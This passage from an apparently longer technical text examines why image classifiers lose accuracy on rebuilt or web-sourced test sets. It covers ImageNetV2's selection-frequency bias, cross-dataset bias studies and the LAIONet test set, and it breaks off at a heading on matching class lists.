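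In a related check on ImageNet, they moved the validation images into the training data, held out 50,000 training images in their place, and trained a ResNet-50 from scratch. They did this five times with different held-out images. Top-5 accuracy on the held-out images was between 92.5% and 92.7%, compared with 92.5% on the validation set and 84.7% on ImageNetV2. If the network's design suited only the validation images, the network should have done worse on the held-out ones. The check is not conclusive, because researchers also tune their designs to do well on the training images.

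Other checks on CIFAR-10 found little:

- About 8% of the old test images are near-copies of training images, and models get almost all of these right. Without them, a model with 93% accuracy would still score 92.4%.
- Retuning the training settings of a VGG network raised its accuracy on the new images from 85.3% to at most 85.8%.
- A network trained to tell old test images from new ones was right 53.1% of the time at best, where guessing gives 50%.

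The team also added half of the new images to the training data and tested on the other half. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), an earlier report on this part of the work, gives accuracies of 85.06% and 85.36% for two random splits, compared with 84.9% without the extra images. The team took the small gain as evidence that there is no large distribution shift, but the test is weak because adding 1,010 images to 50,000 is unlikely to have much effect.

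The remaining explanation is a distribution gap, meaning that the new images differ systematically from the old ones despite the care taken. Recht and colleagues consider this explanation the most likely one and suspect that the gap arises when people choose the images.

### How much the choice of images matters

They made two more ImageNet test sets from the same Flickr candidates to see how much that step could matter. The version of ImageNetV2 described so far is called MatchedFrequency. Threshold0.7 has ten images per class drawn from those with a selection frequency of at least 0.7, and TopImages has the ten images per class that workers selected most often.

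| Test set | Average selection frequency | Average change in top-1 accuracy | Average change in top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MatchedFrequency | 0.73 | −11.8 points | −8.2 points |
| Threshold0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points | −1.2 points |
| TopImages | 0.93 | +2.1 points | +1.8 points |

All three sets come from the same website, and the team checked the labels in each by hand. Yet average top-1 accuracy differs by about 14 points between MatchedFrequency and TopImages. That is roughly the gap between the weakest and strongest networks in the study, excluding AlexNet and a few small networks designed to match it. If the team had built only TopImages, they would have reported that ImageNet models do slightly better on new photographs than on the original test set.

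The team also estimated that it could have built an even harder test set in which every image had a correct label and, on average, more than half of the workers selected each image.

The size of the drop therefore depends heavily on selection frequency, and the 11.8-point drop reflects a fair comparison only if the old and new images have matching selection frequencies.

### Bias from noisy votes

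Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) argue in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that the true selection frequencies of the original and new test sets do not match. An image's true selection frequency is the share of workers who would select it if an unlimited number saw it. Only about ten workers saw each image, so the measured frequency is a noisy estimate. The noise is as likely to raise a measurement as to lower it, but matching the two sets on measured frequency still biases the new set.

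They compare it to matching two piles of coins, one of trick coins that always land heads and one of fair coins. Someone flips every coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that landed heads every time. These have the same record as the trick coins, but they are still fair, and another ten flips would show it.

The Flickr candidates resemble the pile of fair coins. Nobody had filtered them, so their true selection frequencies were lower on average than those of the old validation images, which annotators had already filtered by vote. A candidate's high measured frequency is therefore more likely to be too high by chance than the same measurement for an old image.

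A simple model shows the size of the effect. Let $s$ be an image's true selection frequency. Suppose that $s$ follows a Beta distribution among the candidates, with density $p_F(s)$ and parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$. This is a family of curves between 0 and 1 with mean $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. Suppose that among the old images $s$ follows a Beta distribution with parameters $\alpha+1$ and $\beta$, which is somewhat higher:

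$$p_F(s)\propto s^{\alpha-1}(1-s)^{\beta-1},\qquad p_1(s)=\frac{\alpha+\beta}{\alpha}\,s\,p_F(s)$$

Now $n$ workers look at each image, and $k$ of them select it. To match the two sets, the tester accepts a candidate with a probability proportional to how much more common $k$ votes are among the old images than among the candidates. For Beta distributions this ratio is

$$\frac{p_1(k)}{p_F(k)}=\frac{\alpha+\beta}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{k+\alpha}{n+\alpha+\beta}$$

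An image with true frequency $s$ gets $ns$ votes on average. The ratio is linear in $k$, so replacing $k$ with $ns$ gives the average chance of acceptance for such an image. Multiplying by $p_F(s)$ then gives the distribution of true frequencies in the new set:

$$p_2(s)=p_F(s)\cdot\frac{\alpha+\beta}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{ns+\alpha}{n+\alpha+\beta}=\frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_1(s)+\frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_F(s)$$

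The new set's distribution is a mixture of the distribution the tester wanted and the distribution of the unfiltered candidates. Adding workers reduces the share that comes from the unfiltered candidates, but no finite number of workers reduces it to zero.

With ten workers and $\alpha=\beta=2$, the weights are 10/14 and 4/14, so the new set behaves as if two-sevenths of it were unfiltered candidates. The true selection frequency averages 60% among the old images and 50% among the candidates, so it averages about 57% in the new set. The tester could not detect this difference from the recorded votes, because the matching ensures that the measured average in the new set is 60%. Detecting it would require showing the images to new workers. With 40 workers per image instead of ten, the true average would be about 59%.

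For example, if eight out of ten workers select an image, the expected true selection frequency is 73% for an old image and 71% for a candidate.

### Measuring again with 40 workers

Engstrom and colleagues chose the Beta distributions for illustration, so the model does not show how large the bias was in ImageNetV2. To measure it, they showed all of the ImageNetV2 images and a sample of the old validation images to new workers, with 40 workers per image. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new ones. In the first study, the average for the new images had been two points higher than for the old ones.

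Both figures are higher than before, probably because the second study paid more and admitted only workers with a good record. The workers could not tell which set an image came from, so these changes should have affected both sets about equally.

The bias also appears in the votes from the first study, where the difference in workers has no effect. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five votes per image instead of ten, the drop in accuracy grew from 12 to 14 points, as expected if noise is the cause. In another test, they matched images using five of the votes and checked the matches with the rest. The matched images averaged 71% on the votes used to choose them and 69% on the others.

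They then estimated what accuracy on ImageNetV2 would be if its true selection frequencies followed the same distribution as those of the old images. This means weighting the new images so that easy and hard ones appear in the old proportions:

$$A_{\text{adjusted}}=\int_0^1 \Pr\big[\text{correct}\mid s\big]\;p_1(s)\,ds$$

Here the probability of a correct answer comes from the new images, and $p_1$ comes from the old ones. Nobody can observe $s$ directly, so the paper estimates the integral in three ways.

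1. Using the 40-worker frequencies as if they were exact reduces the average drop from 11.7 to 5.7 points. Some bias remains, because even 40 votes are noisy.
2. A standard correction called the jackknife leaves out one worker at a time, observes how the estimate changes with fewer votes, and uses this to remove most of the remaining bias. The drop is then 4.6 points.
3. The third method models the noise directly. It fits a mixture of three Beta distributions to the true frequencies and a smooth curve to accuracy at each frequency. This gives a drop of 3.6 points, with an uncertainty of 1.5 points either way.

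By the last estimate, the mismatch in selection frequency accounts for 8.1 of the 11.7 points. This estimate depends on the shape of the fitted curves, although the paper reports that it changes little when the curves have more or fewer free parameters. The three estimates also fall in the order the theory predicts, since each method removes more of the bias than the one before.

The remaining 3.6 points may include some bias. Some workers select more images than others whatever the pictures show, which adds noise that the correction does not account for. The old images have also passed two votes, several years apart, while the new images have passed only the more recent one. If workers in 2010 had slightly different ideas of what counts as a "throne", they might have rejected some of the new images. Either effect would mean that model failure explains less of the drop.

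### Are the new images harder for people?

If the new images are harder, people should have more trouble with them too. Recht and colleagues tested this with CIFAR-10. They took the roughly 5% of images in each test set that the most models misclassified, and asked nine graduate students to label them without telling the students which set each image came from. Four students did better on the old images and five on the new ones, and on average the students were 0.8 points more accurate on the new ones. Only 115 of the images were new, so the test could have missed a difference of several points.

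Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) ran a much more thorough comparison on ImageNet in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*. Five of them learned the 1,000 classes from images in the original validation set, wrote a guide to the easily confused classes, and then labelled 1,000 other images from that set and 1,000 from ImageNetV2 in mixed order. They could consult the guide and 100 training images per class. The work took each person about 36 hours. An answer from a person or a model counted as correct if it was any valid label for the image.

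On this measure, the five people scored between 0.5 points higher and 0.9 points lower on the new images than on the old ones. Three models lost between 5.3 and 8.4 points. The table gives accuracy for two of the people and two of the models. These two people had not seen any of the test images before, but the other three had helped to prepare the valid labels at least six months earlier. FixRes is a large network that was first trained on a billion Instagram images.

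| | All images, old | All images, new | Objects only, old | Objects only, new | Quickly labelled, old | Quickly labelled, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2% | 75.7% | 82.5% | 72.8% | 86.8% | 79.6% |
| FixRes | 95.5% | 89.6% | 95.0% | 89.1% | 96.2% | 92.3% |
| Person D | 95.7% | 94.8% | 98.8% | 98.4% | 99.3% | 98.3% |
| Person E | 97.2% | 96.5% | 98.8% | 97.0% | 99.5% | 98.6% |

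Shankar and colleagues conclude that people have no trouble with the shift to ImageNetV2, and that a classifier could therefore be equally accurate on both sets. But with 1,000 images per set, chance could easily hide a real drop of one or two points in human accuracy. The five participants were also experts by the end of their training, and the study included no one with less practice.

This need not contradict the finding that crowd workers select the new images less often, because the two studies asked people to do different things. A crowd worker glances over 48 pictures and decides whether each shows, for example, a throne. The trained labellers spent a median of 26 seconds on an image, and up to 40 minutes on a difficult one, so a harder image may have taken them longer without causing a mistake. The labelling times weakly support this, since the labellers' median time was at most a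 minute for 756 of the old images but only 714 of the new ones.

Most of the models' accuracy drop remains on these images, which people label quickly and almost always correctly. It shrinks from 5.9 to 3.9 points for FixRes and from about 8.5 to 7.2 for ResNet-50. If models did worse on the new images only because those images are harder for people, the drop should have nearly disappeared.

### What remains of the original claim

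Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to the models' inability to handle images slightly harder than the old ones. The remeasurement supports this for ImageNet, since workers did find the new images harder to match to their labels, but it makes the failure look smaller. A loss of 11.7 points between two equally difficult sets would mean that a published accuracy is a poor guide even to photographs collected in the same way. After the correction, the loss at equal difficulty is about 3.6 points, and the other 8.1 come from the new test set being harder than its makers intended.

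The ranking of models stays the same despite all of this, so someone choosing among these networks for photographs of this kind can still use the old scores. The case against overfitting is a little weaker. Engstrom and colleagues measured a slope of 1.13 before their correction and 1.01, with an uncertainty of 0.09, after it. The new slope still shows no diminishing returns, but it is no longer evidence that better models lose less accuracy. Overfitting that reduced accuracy by the same amount for every model would also produce a slope of 1. Some of the remaining 3.6-point drop could therefore come from overfitting, and the main evidence against that is now the check with held-out training images.

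In a later reply, *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) tested 315 models and attributed a substantial part of the ImageNetV2 drop to images with several valid labels. This share cannot simply be added to the 8.1 points, because fewer workers may select an image that shows several things.

None of these corrections applies to CIFAR-10.1, whose makers did not match images by votes, so its drop of 3 to 15 points is unchanged. The cause is still unclear, but a second rebuild suggests that the drop is not limited to images chosen by the two people who built that set. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) describes CIFAR-10.2, which was also drawn from Tiny Images and closely followed the original procedure, but with different annotators from those of CIFAR-10.1. *Deephys* (2023), which compares how the individual units of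 a network respond to different datasets, reports accuracy about 10% lower on CIFAR-10.2 than on CIFAR-10. The units responded to nearly the same features in both sets, such as dogs or planes. But among the images that the network confused, the researchers found many more difficult and mislabelled ones in the new set, and a correct answer for a mislabelled image is counted as an error.

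## Images from a different source: dataset bias and web-scraped test sets

The images in ImageNetV2 come from the same website as ImageNet's validation images, and the selection process was meant to match the original. Most image collections differ from each other far more than these two do. For example, one may consist of holiday photos from Flickr and another of product pictures from online shops. A classifier trained on the first may do badly on the second even if both contain the same classes. Researchers call such systematic differences between collections **dataset bias**.

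Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, point out that nobody can measure dataset bias directly, because that would mean comparing a dataset with the whole visual world, and any sample of that world is itself a dataset with its own biases. They used two indirect tests instead. In one, they trained a classifier on one dataset and tested it on others. In the other, they used a classifier to predict which dataset an image came from.

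### Training on one dataset and testing on another

For the first test, Torralba and Efros took six datasets then in use by researchers. They trained a classifier on each dataset to find images containing a car, using 500 images with a car and 2,000 without. They then tested every classifier on all six datasets, using 50 images with a car and 1,000 without from each. The score is average precision, which is high if the classifier ranks the images with cars above the rest. A perfect ranking scores 100 and a random one about 5.

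| Dataset | Its own classifier on its own images | Its own classifier on the other five datasets (average) | The other five classifiers on its images (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUN09 | 28.2 | 19.8 | 10.6 |
| LabelMe | 34.0 | 24.5 | 28.5 |
| PASCAL VOC | 35.2 | 32.6 | 22.7 |
| ImageNet | 57.4 | 34.4 | 29.4 |
| Caltech-101 | 96.9 | 26.7 | 39.4 |
| MSRC | 68.4 | 26.8 | 34.1 |
| Average | 53.4 | 27.5 | 27.5 |

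On average, the score fell from 53.4 on a classifier's own dataset to 27.5 on the others. The loss for a single classifier is harder to interpret, because it depends on how easy its own test images are. PASCAL's classifier lost only 7% of its score, but its score was already low, and it did better on ImageNet's cars (43.9) than on PASCAL's. When the task was to find people instead of cars, ImageNet's classifier scored 20.7 on ImageNet and 33.9 elsewhere, mainly because the people in Caltech-101 and MSRC were easy to find. Comparing the first and last columns of the table avoids this problem, because the test images stay the same and only the training data changes.

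Torralba and Efros suggest four causes of dataset bias. Collectors prefer certain kinds of images, such as street scenes or nature scenes (selection bias). Photographers tend to photograph objects in similar ways (capture bias). In 2011, for example, an image search for "mug" returned almost only mugs with the handle on the right. Labellers use different words for the same thing, such as "grass" and "lawn" (label bias). Datasets also differ in the images that do *not* show the object (negative set bias). When Torralba and Efros mixed in such images from all six datasets, the scores for locating cars fell by 16% to 20% on SUN09, LabelMe and PASCAL, but not on ImageNet.

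*A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias* (Tommasi, Patricia and colleagues, 2015) later found a case where the negative images made most of the difference. A classifier trained to recognise cows on the MSRCORID dataset scored only 13.8 on PASCAL. The score rose to 65.2 when the test kept PASCAL's cows but took the images without cows from MSRCORID. The classifier could recognise PASCAL's cows reasonably well, but it also mistook many of PASCAL's other images for cows.

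Torralba and Efros also worked out what a training image is worth on another dataset. Let $AP^{\,j}_{i}(n)$ be the average precision on dataset $j$ after training on $n$ examples from dataset $i$. The value $\alpha$ of one example from $i$ is the number that satisfies

$$AP^{\,j}_{j}(n)=AP^{\,j}_{i}(n/\alpha)$$

On the PASCAL test, $\alpha$ was 0.26 for LabelMe's cars, so it took almost four LabelMe cars to replace one PASCAL car. A modest improvement on PASCAL required about ten times the 1,250 cars available there, equivalent to about 50,000 LabelMe cars.

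### Naming the dataset

Torralba and Efros trained a simple classifier on 1,000 images from each of 12 datasets and had it identify which dataset new images came from. It was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing, and was still improving as they added training images. This was partly because some datasets consisted of city scenes and others of single objects. But even when the images showed only cropped cars from five datasets, the classifier was right 61% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Caltech-101 had mostly side views, ImageNet had many racing cars, and small objects often hid part of the cars in LabelMe.

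Researchers have since built much larger collections, partly in the hope of reducing such biases. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the test on six of them:

- YFCC, 100 million images from Flickr
- CC, 12 million captioned images from the web
- DataComp, a billion captioned images from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages
- WIT, 11.5 million captioned images from Wikipedia
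- LAION, two billion captioned images from Common Crawl
- the full ImageNet database of 14 million images

A modern network trained on a million images each from YFCC, CC and DataComp named the source of new images correctly 84.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Of the 20 possible sets of three collections, 16 gave an accuracy above 80%. The hardest set, at 62.8%, was CC, DataComp and LAION. DataComp and LAION are hard to tell apart, probably because both come from Common Crawl and both teams filtered their images with CLIP, an OpenAI model that measures how well a picture and a text match. A network with only 7,000 parameters still scored 72.4% on YFCC, CC and DataComp.

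The network had not simply memorised its training images. When Liu and He drew three "datasets" at random from YFCC alone, a network could memorise the labels of a small training set, but it was right on only about a third of new images, which is chance level. Twenty machine learning researchers averaged only 45.4% at telling the real datasets apart, though they could browse labelled examples for as long as they liked.

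Liu and He also trained a network to tell ImageNet's validation images from ImageNetV2's. With only 8,000 training images from each set, it was right 81.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In an earlier check of the same kind on CIFAR-10 and its rebuilt test set, accuracy was little better than guessing. The ImageNetV2 result confirms that the two sets differ systematically, but it doesn't show that the differences affect how hard the images are to classify.

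### What gives a dataset away

Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, investigated what the networks were using by removing most of the information from YFCC, CC and DataComp images and training a new network on what was left. Their network scored 82.0% when trained on the original images, with a shorter training run than Liu and He's.

| What remains of each image | Accuracy at naming the dataset |
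|---|---|
| Original image | 82.0% |
| Fine detail only (high frequencies) | 79.2% |
| Outlines of objects | 73.2% |
| Estimated distance of each pixel from the camera | 73.1% |
| Coarse structure only (low frequencies) | 70.4% |
| A map of which object or surface each pixel belongs to | 69.8% |
| A one-sentence caption written by a model | 63.8% |
| Labelled boxes around the objects | 61.9% |
| The original pixels in random order | 52.2% |
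| The average colour | 48.5% |
| Guessing | 33.3% |

Almost every property of the images gives some clue to their source. YFCC's images are darker than the others, show more outdoor scenes and people, and contain more different objects per image. DataComp has many products, logos and plain white backgrounds, and CC falls in between. Zeng and colleagues trace these differences to how the teams built the collections. Flickr users upload personal photos and landscapes, while web pages contain a lot of advertising and graphics. DataComp's makers also kept images that resembled ImageNet's, which tend to show a single object. They also kept images that matched their captions well, as measured by CLIP, and this may favour pictures with writing in them.

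Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, argue that much of the networks' accuracy at naming an image's dataset is unrelated to what the images show. The datasets contain images of different sizes, and resizing them for a network leaves faint traces that depend on the original size. To isolate these traces, Saleknia and Sabokrou shrank each image, enlarged it again and subtracted the original from the result. Networks trained only on these differences named the correct dataset 88% to 89% of the time, compared with 84% to 87% when trained on the images themselves. The researchers also made meaningless textures of 100 by 100 pixels, a common size in DataComp, and networks trained on the real images assigned 75% to 83% of them to DataComp.

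Liu and He had tried to rule out explanations of this kind by adding noise or blur to all the images, and accuracy stayed between 75% and 81%. Traces of resizing may survive these changes. When Saleknia and Sabokrou shrank every image to half the usual size and enlarged it again before training, accuracy fell to between 68% and 72%. Shrinking also removes real detail, so not all of the drop comes from removing the traces.

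They then estimated how much the content of the images differs. They described each image with DINOv2, a general-purpose vision model whose training makes it less sensitive to resizing, and used a program to sort the descriptions into three groups without the dataset names. When they paired the groups with the datasets in the way that gave the highest accuracy, only 47% of the images were matched correctly. This probably understates the difference, because the program might separate people from objects, for example, and those groups would not match the datasets even if one dataset had twice as many people as another. A simple classifier trained on the same descriptions with the dataset names reached 67%. That is close to the 64% that Zeng and colleagues got from one-sentence captions, which can hardly preserve traces of resizing. The content of the three datasets therefore does differ, but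 by less than a naming accuracy of 85% suggests.

The cues that reveal an image's source can differ between fields. *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging* (2025) found that networks could identify the source of a chest X-ray with high accuracy, mainly from its brightness and texture rather than the patient's anatomy.

### Does a recognisable dataset produce worse models?

How easily a classifier can tell two datasets apart does not show whether a model trained on one will work on the other. In an example from Tommasi and colleagues, ETH80, a collection of pictures taken in a laboratory, was very easy to tell from MSRCORID. Yet a classifier trained on ETH80's toy cars scored 93.5 on MSRCORID's real ones. For cows, the score with the same pair of datasets was only 4.1.

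Liu and He therefore also repeated the cross-dataset test. The six collections don't share a set of classes, so Liu and He could not compare classification accuracy and instead used a pre-training task called MoCo v3. In this task, a network receives two randomly altered versions of each image and learns to pick out the matching pair among many other images. The table gives the loss on new images, which measures how badly the network does this task, not how well it classifies images. Lower numbers are better.

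| Trained on | YFCC | CC | DataComp | WIT | LAION | ImageNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YFCC | **1.76** | 2.20 | 2.67 | 2.08 | 2.76 | 2.03 | 2.25 |
| CC | 1.97 | **1.76** | 1.89 | 2.01 | 1.87 | 1.97 | 1.91 |
| DataComp | 2.22 | 1.89 | **1.77** | 2.16 | 1.80 | 2.02 | 1.98 |
| WIT | 1.97 | 2.06 | 2.24 | **1.74** | 2.29 | 2.00 | 2.05 |
| LAION | 2.33 | 1.90 | 1.79 | 2.24 | **1.78** | 2.10 | 2.02 |
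| ImageNet | 1.94 | 2.08 | 2.04 | 2.16 | 2.23 | **1.74** | 2.03 |
| All six combined | 1.94 | 1.84 | 1.82 | 1.92 | 1.85 | 1.86 | **1.87** |

In every column, the network trained on the same collection did best, but the size of the gap varied widely. On LAION's images, a network trained on DataComp did almost as well as LAION's own (a loss of 1.80 against 1.78), while one trained on YFCC did much worse (2.76). The network trained on a mixture of all six collections had the lowest average loss, although its training set was no larger than the others.

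The gaps were much smaller when Liu and He used a task in which the network fills in hidden parts of an image. A network still usually did best on its own collection, but LAION's network tied with DataComp's on DataComp. These results don't measure how many labels a classifier would get wrong on images from another collection, because that requires a test set with labels.

### LAIONet: ImageNet's classes, chosen by caption

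Shirali and Hardt (2024), in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, built a labelled test set of this kind. They asked what ImageNet would look like if someone had chosen its images from the web by their captions alone. They started from LAION-400M, an earlier version of LAION with 400 million captioned images that Common Crawl collected between 2014 and 2021.

Each ImageNet class corresponds to a WordNet entry, which has a list of synonyms, called lemmas, and a short definition. An image qualified for a class if its caption met two conditions. First, the caption had to contain at least one of the lemmas, which was true of 21 million images. Second, the caption as a whole had to be close in meaning to the name and definition of the class. To measure this, Shirali and Hardt used the part of CLIP that turns a text into a list of numbers (an embedding), and compared the embedding $u$ of the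 caption with the embedding $v$ of the class text by their cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The result is 1 if the two embeddings point in the same direction, and it decreases as the angle between them grows. Shirali and Hardt required at least 0.82, because a higher threshold would have left many classes without images.

The second condition deals with words with several meanings. "Puma" is a lemma of the class "cougar", but most web captions containing it are about the sports brand. These captions have little in common with WordNet's definition of the class, a large American cat, so they fall below the threshold.

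Shirali and Hardt then removed images that qualified for more than one class, that LAION marks as unsafe, or that contain the class name as written text. The finished set, LAIONet, has 822,000 images in 915 of the 1,000 classes.

Networks from four families, all trained on ImageNet, had top-1 accuracy 5 to 12 percentage points lower on LAIONet than on the ImageNet validation set. Most of the more accurate models lost at least 10 points. Models that had first trained on the full ImageNet database lost slightly less accuracy.

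### Weighting classes by how often they occur

These figures give every class the same weight, as the ImageNet validation set does with its 50 images per class. LAIONet's classes vary widely in size. According to Shirali and Hardt (2025), in the journal version of the paper, 30% of them have fewer than 75 images and 5% have fewer than six, although the average is about 900. If $r_k$ is the share of images in class $k$ that a model gets right, $n_k$ is the number of images in that class, and there are $K$ classes and $N$ images, there are two ways to average:

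$$A_{\text{equal}}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k,\qquad A_{\text{weighted}}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{n_k}{N}\,r_k$$

For example, suppose a model correctly classifies 90% of 100 whippet images and 60% of 900 laptop images. Its accuracy is 75% if each class counts equally and 63% if each image counts equally.

On LAIONet, weighting classes by frequency lowered accuracy by another 5 to 10 points, because models tended to do somewhat worse on the more common classes. Shirali and Hardt suggest this is because common objects come in more varieties. Accuracy on ImageNet's own images also fell when they applied LAIONet's class weights. The extra loss therefore comes at least partly from giving more weight to classes that are difficult in both sets, and isn't a sign that LAIONet's images are harder.

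The weights also may not match how often people encounter each object, because they reflect how often its class appears in captions that passed the filter. For the animal shelter, the right weights would be each breed's share of the dogs people bring in.

### The argument for choosing by caption

Shirali and Hardt suggested that accuracy may drop on LAIONet because the images within each class are more varied than ImageNet's. They used CLIP embeddings to compare all pairs of images within each class, and in almost two-thirds of the classes LAIONet's images were significantly less alike than ImageNet's. Models also did worst in the classes where LAIONet was more varied.

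Why are ImageNet's images so alike? Their explanation is a causal argument about how each dataset came about:

1. For each class $y$ there is a distribution $p(x\mid y)$ of all the images $x$ that belong to it. An unbiased dataset would sample from this distribution.
2. Nobody can do that, so collectors apply some rule of selection. They end up with a sample of the images that satisfy the rule.
3. In LAIONet the rule uses only the caption. Once the caption is fixed, nothing else about the image affects its chances.
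4. A caption contains much less information than an image, and the rule looks only for the name and definition of the class, not for words that describe the picture. It should therefore accept images of a given class at about the same rate whatever they look like.
5. In ImageNet, people saw the images before accepting them. They could prefer images that looked typical of the class.

Bayes' rule gives the effect of a selection $S$ on the images of a class:

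$$p(x\mid y,\,S=1)=p(x\mid y)\cdot\frac{\Pr[S=1\mid x,y]}{\Pr[S=1\mid y]}$$

The ratio of acceptance rates for different kinds of image determines how much filtering distorts a dataset. Suppose half of all whippet photographs show the dog standing in profile and half show it curled under a blanket, and annotators accept 90% of the first kind and 30% of the second. In the finished dataset, three-quarters of the whippets stand in profile. If a filter that uses only captions accepts both kinds equally often, the ratio is 1 and the proportions don't change.

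Step 4 is the weakest, because people write captions about their pictures. The owner of the whippet under the blanket may caption the photo "lazy Sunday" without naming the breed, and a search for "whippet" will then miss it. The causal diagram in the journal version allows for a direct link between image and text. A caption that closely matches a dictionary definition may also be more typical of a shop or an encyclopedia than of a family album.

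### Three experiments on ImageNet's selection

Shirali and Hardt support the argument with three experiments that test whether the look of an image affected its chances of entering ImageNet.

The version of ImageNetV2 with the lowest average selection frequency was about as varied as LAIONet, and the two versions with higher frequencies were closer to the original ImageNet. This is the best evidence for the argument, because the three versions differ only in how their images were selected.

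The second experiment used ImageNet-Captions, a dataset from *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) that pairs about a third of ImageNet's training images with their original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags. Most of these texts fit their image's class well, but for a sizeable minority, on average at least 5% of the other WordNet entries were a better match. Text alone probably doesn't explain how those images ended up in their classes. But the search engines may have used text that the researchers could not recover, such as the words on the surrounding web page.

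In the third experiment, they searched LAION for the caption most similar to each of these Flickr texts and collected the corresponding images. If ImageNet's images had been selected by text alone, the new images should have been about as varied as the old ones, but they were significantly more varied in almost 70% of the classes. However, many of the matches were loose because a similarity of 0.7 was enough. With stricter matching, the new set looked more like ImageNet, but a difference remained.

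The third experiment changes both the source of the images and the method of selecting them. Flickr is a site for photographs, while LAION covers the whole web, including drawings and adverts. The LAIONet images that ImageNet models got wrong included paintings of Egyptian cats and cartoons of hens. If ImageNet's collectors had found few such images on Flickr, the dataset would contain few of them even if annotators had rejected none.

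### CLIP as a filter and as a measure of difficulty

Shirali and Hardt also tested whether the drop occurs because LAIONet's images are harder, and concluded that they are not, at least for CLIP. They used zero-shot classification, in which CLIP assigns each image to the class whose text best matches it, without training on ImageNet's labels. CLIP's accuracy on LAIONet and ImageNet differed by only 2%.

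This is weak evidence, because the images were selected partly with CLIP. LAION-400M contains only images whose CLIP embeddings have a cosine similarity of at least 0.3 with those of their captions. Shirali and Hardt then kept only the captions that CLIP's text embeddings place close to the class. An image close to such a caption also tends to be close to the class, which makes CLIP's zero-shot classification more likely to be correct. Shirali and Hardt acknowledge in the journal version that CLIP may have an advantage on LAIONet and that its accuracy there calls for caution.

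A second version of LAIONet uses MPNet, a text-only model, instead of CLIP to choose captions. It has 831,000 images in 938 classes, and ImageNet models lost 10 to 15 points of accuracy on it, more than on the original LAIONet. The drop is therefore not caused by choosing captions with CLIP. But the choice of text filter can change the result by several points, either because CLIP's filter removes some difficult images or because MPNet's lets in more mislabeled ones.

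Both versions still depend on the filter that LAION's makers applied, which used the images to exclude any that did not match their captions. Step 3 of the argument is therefore, strictly speaking, false for LAIONet. The filter probably makes LAIONet less varied than a collection chosen purely by caption, so it should have reduced the contrast with ImageNet.

Nobody checked LAIONet's labels one by one, but Shirali and Hardt inspected samples and found classes whose names mean something different in captions than in ImageNet. For example, ImageNet's "brass" means a memorial plaque, while web captions use the word for anything made of the metal, so a model that doesn't label a brass ornament "brass" isn't really wrong. They report that only a small share of classes have very large losses. When they kept only the 50 images in each class with the closest captions, the better models still dropped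 by 7 to 10 points. But LAIONet has no equivalent of the experiment in which trained people labelled ImageNet and ImageNetV2 side by side, so it is unclear how many of its images a careful person would also get "wrong".

### Source, selection and class frequency

Two image collections can differ in which images were available, who or what selected them, and how often each class occurs. The comparisons above involve different combinations of these.

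| Comparison | Available images | Selection | Class frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2's three versions with each other | Same | Stricter or looser votes | Same |
| ImageNet with LAIONet, classes weighted equally | Flickr and image search, then the captioned web | People, then a caption filter | Same |
| LAIONet weighted equally, then by frequency | Same | Same | Changed |
| ImageNet weighted equally, then by LAIONet's frequencies | Same | Same | Changed |

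The 5 to 12 points that models lose on LAIONet combine the effects of a different pool of images and a different method of selection. Separating them would require applying the caption filter to Flickr images or paying annotators to vote on LAION images. The ImageNetV2 results suggest that selection accounts for a substantial part of the loss, since changing only the voting rules had a large effect on accuracy there, but they don't rule out a large effect from the pool.

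### Other test sets from web collections

*TiC-DataComp-Net* is a similar test set that adds the date of each image. *TiC-CLIP* (2023) built it by searching CommonPool, a large pool of captioned web images, for captions that mention exactly one ImageNet class, and left out the step that compares texts using CLIP to avoid biasing the selection. The dates let researchers measure a model's accuracy for each period and see whether it declines on images newer than the training data.

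LAION-C, from 2025, is a corruption test, though its name makes it easy to mistake for a test set of images from a new source. Li and colleagues made it by distorting images from the 2012 ImageNet validation set, and it contains no images from LAION.

In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) asked whether researchers would have preferred the same network designs if they had spent the 2010s competing on another dataset. They chose 1,000 WordNet classes that do not occur in ImageNet and found 1,000 images for each in LAION-5B, a collection of more than five billion captioned images from the web. They matched captions to classes with a text-only model that had never been trained on ImageNet, and no person checked the labels.

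Salaudeen and Hardt then trained nine network designs, from AlexNet to recent ones, from scratch on these images, with the same tuning budget for each. Accuracy ranged from about 40% to 60%, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet, but the designs ranked in exactly the same order. The stable rankings seen on ImageNetV2 therefore also held with new classes, a new source and automatic labels. Since every network was retrained on the new data, this result supports choosing a network *design* by its ImageNet score. An ImageNet classifier used on web images without retraining still loses accuracy, as measured on LAIONet.

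## Matching the classes of two datasets

ImageNetV2 and LAIONet use ImageNet's own classes, so testers can compare a classifier's answer directly with the label. Most other datasets have their own classes, so testers need a **label mapping**, a rule set in advance for which classes of one dataset count as which classes of the other. For example, the mapping determines whether an ImageNet classifier is correct when it answers "whippet" for a picture labeled "dog".

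A corruption test needs no class mapping, because the original labels still apply. With images from another source, a classifier may score low because it failed to recognise the objects, or because the mapping caused reasonable answers to be counted as wrong.

### How class lists differ

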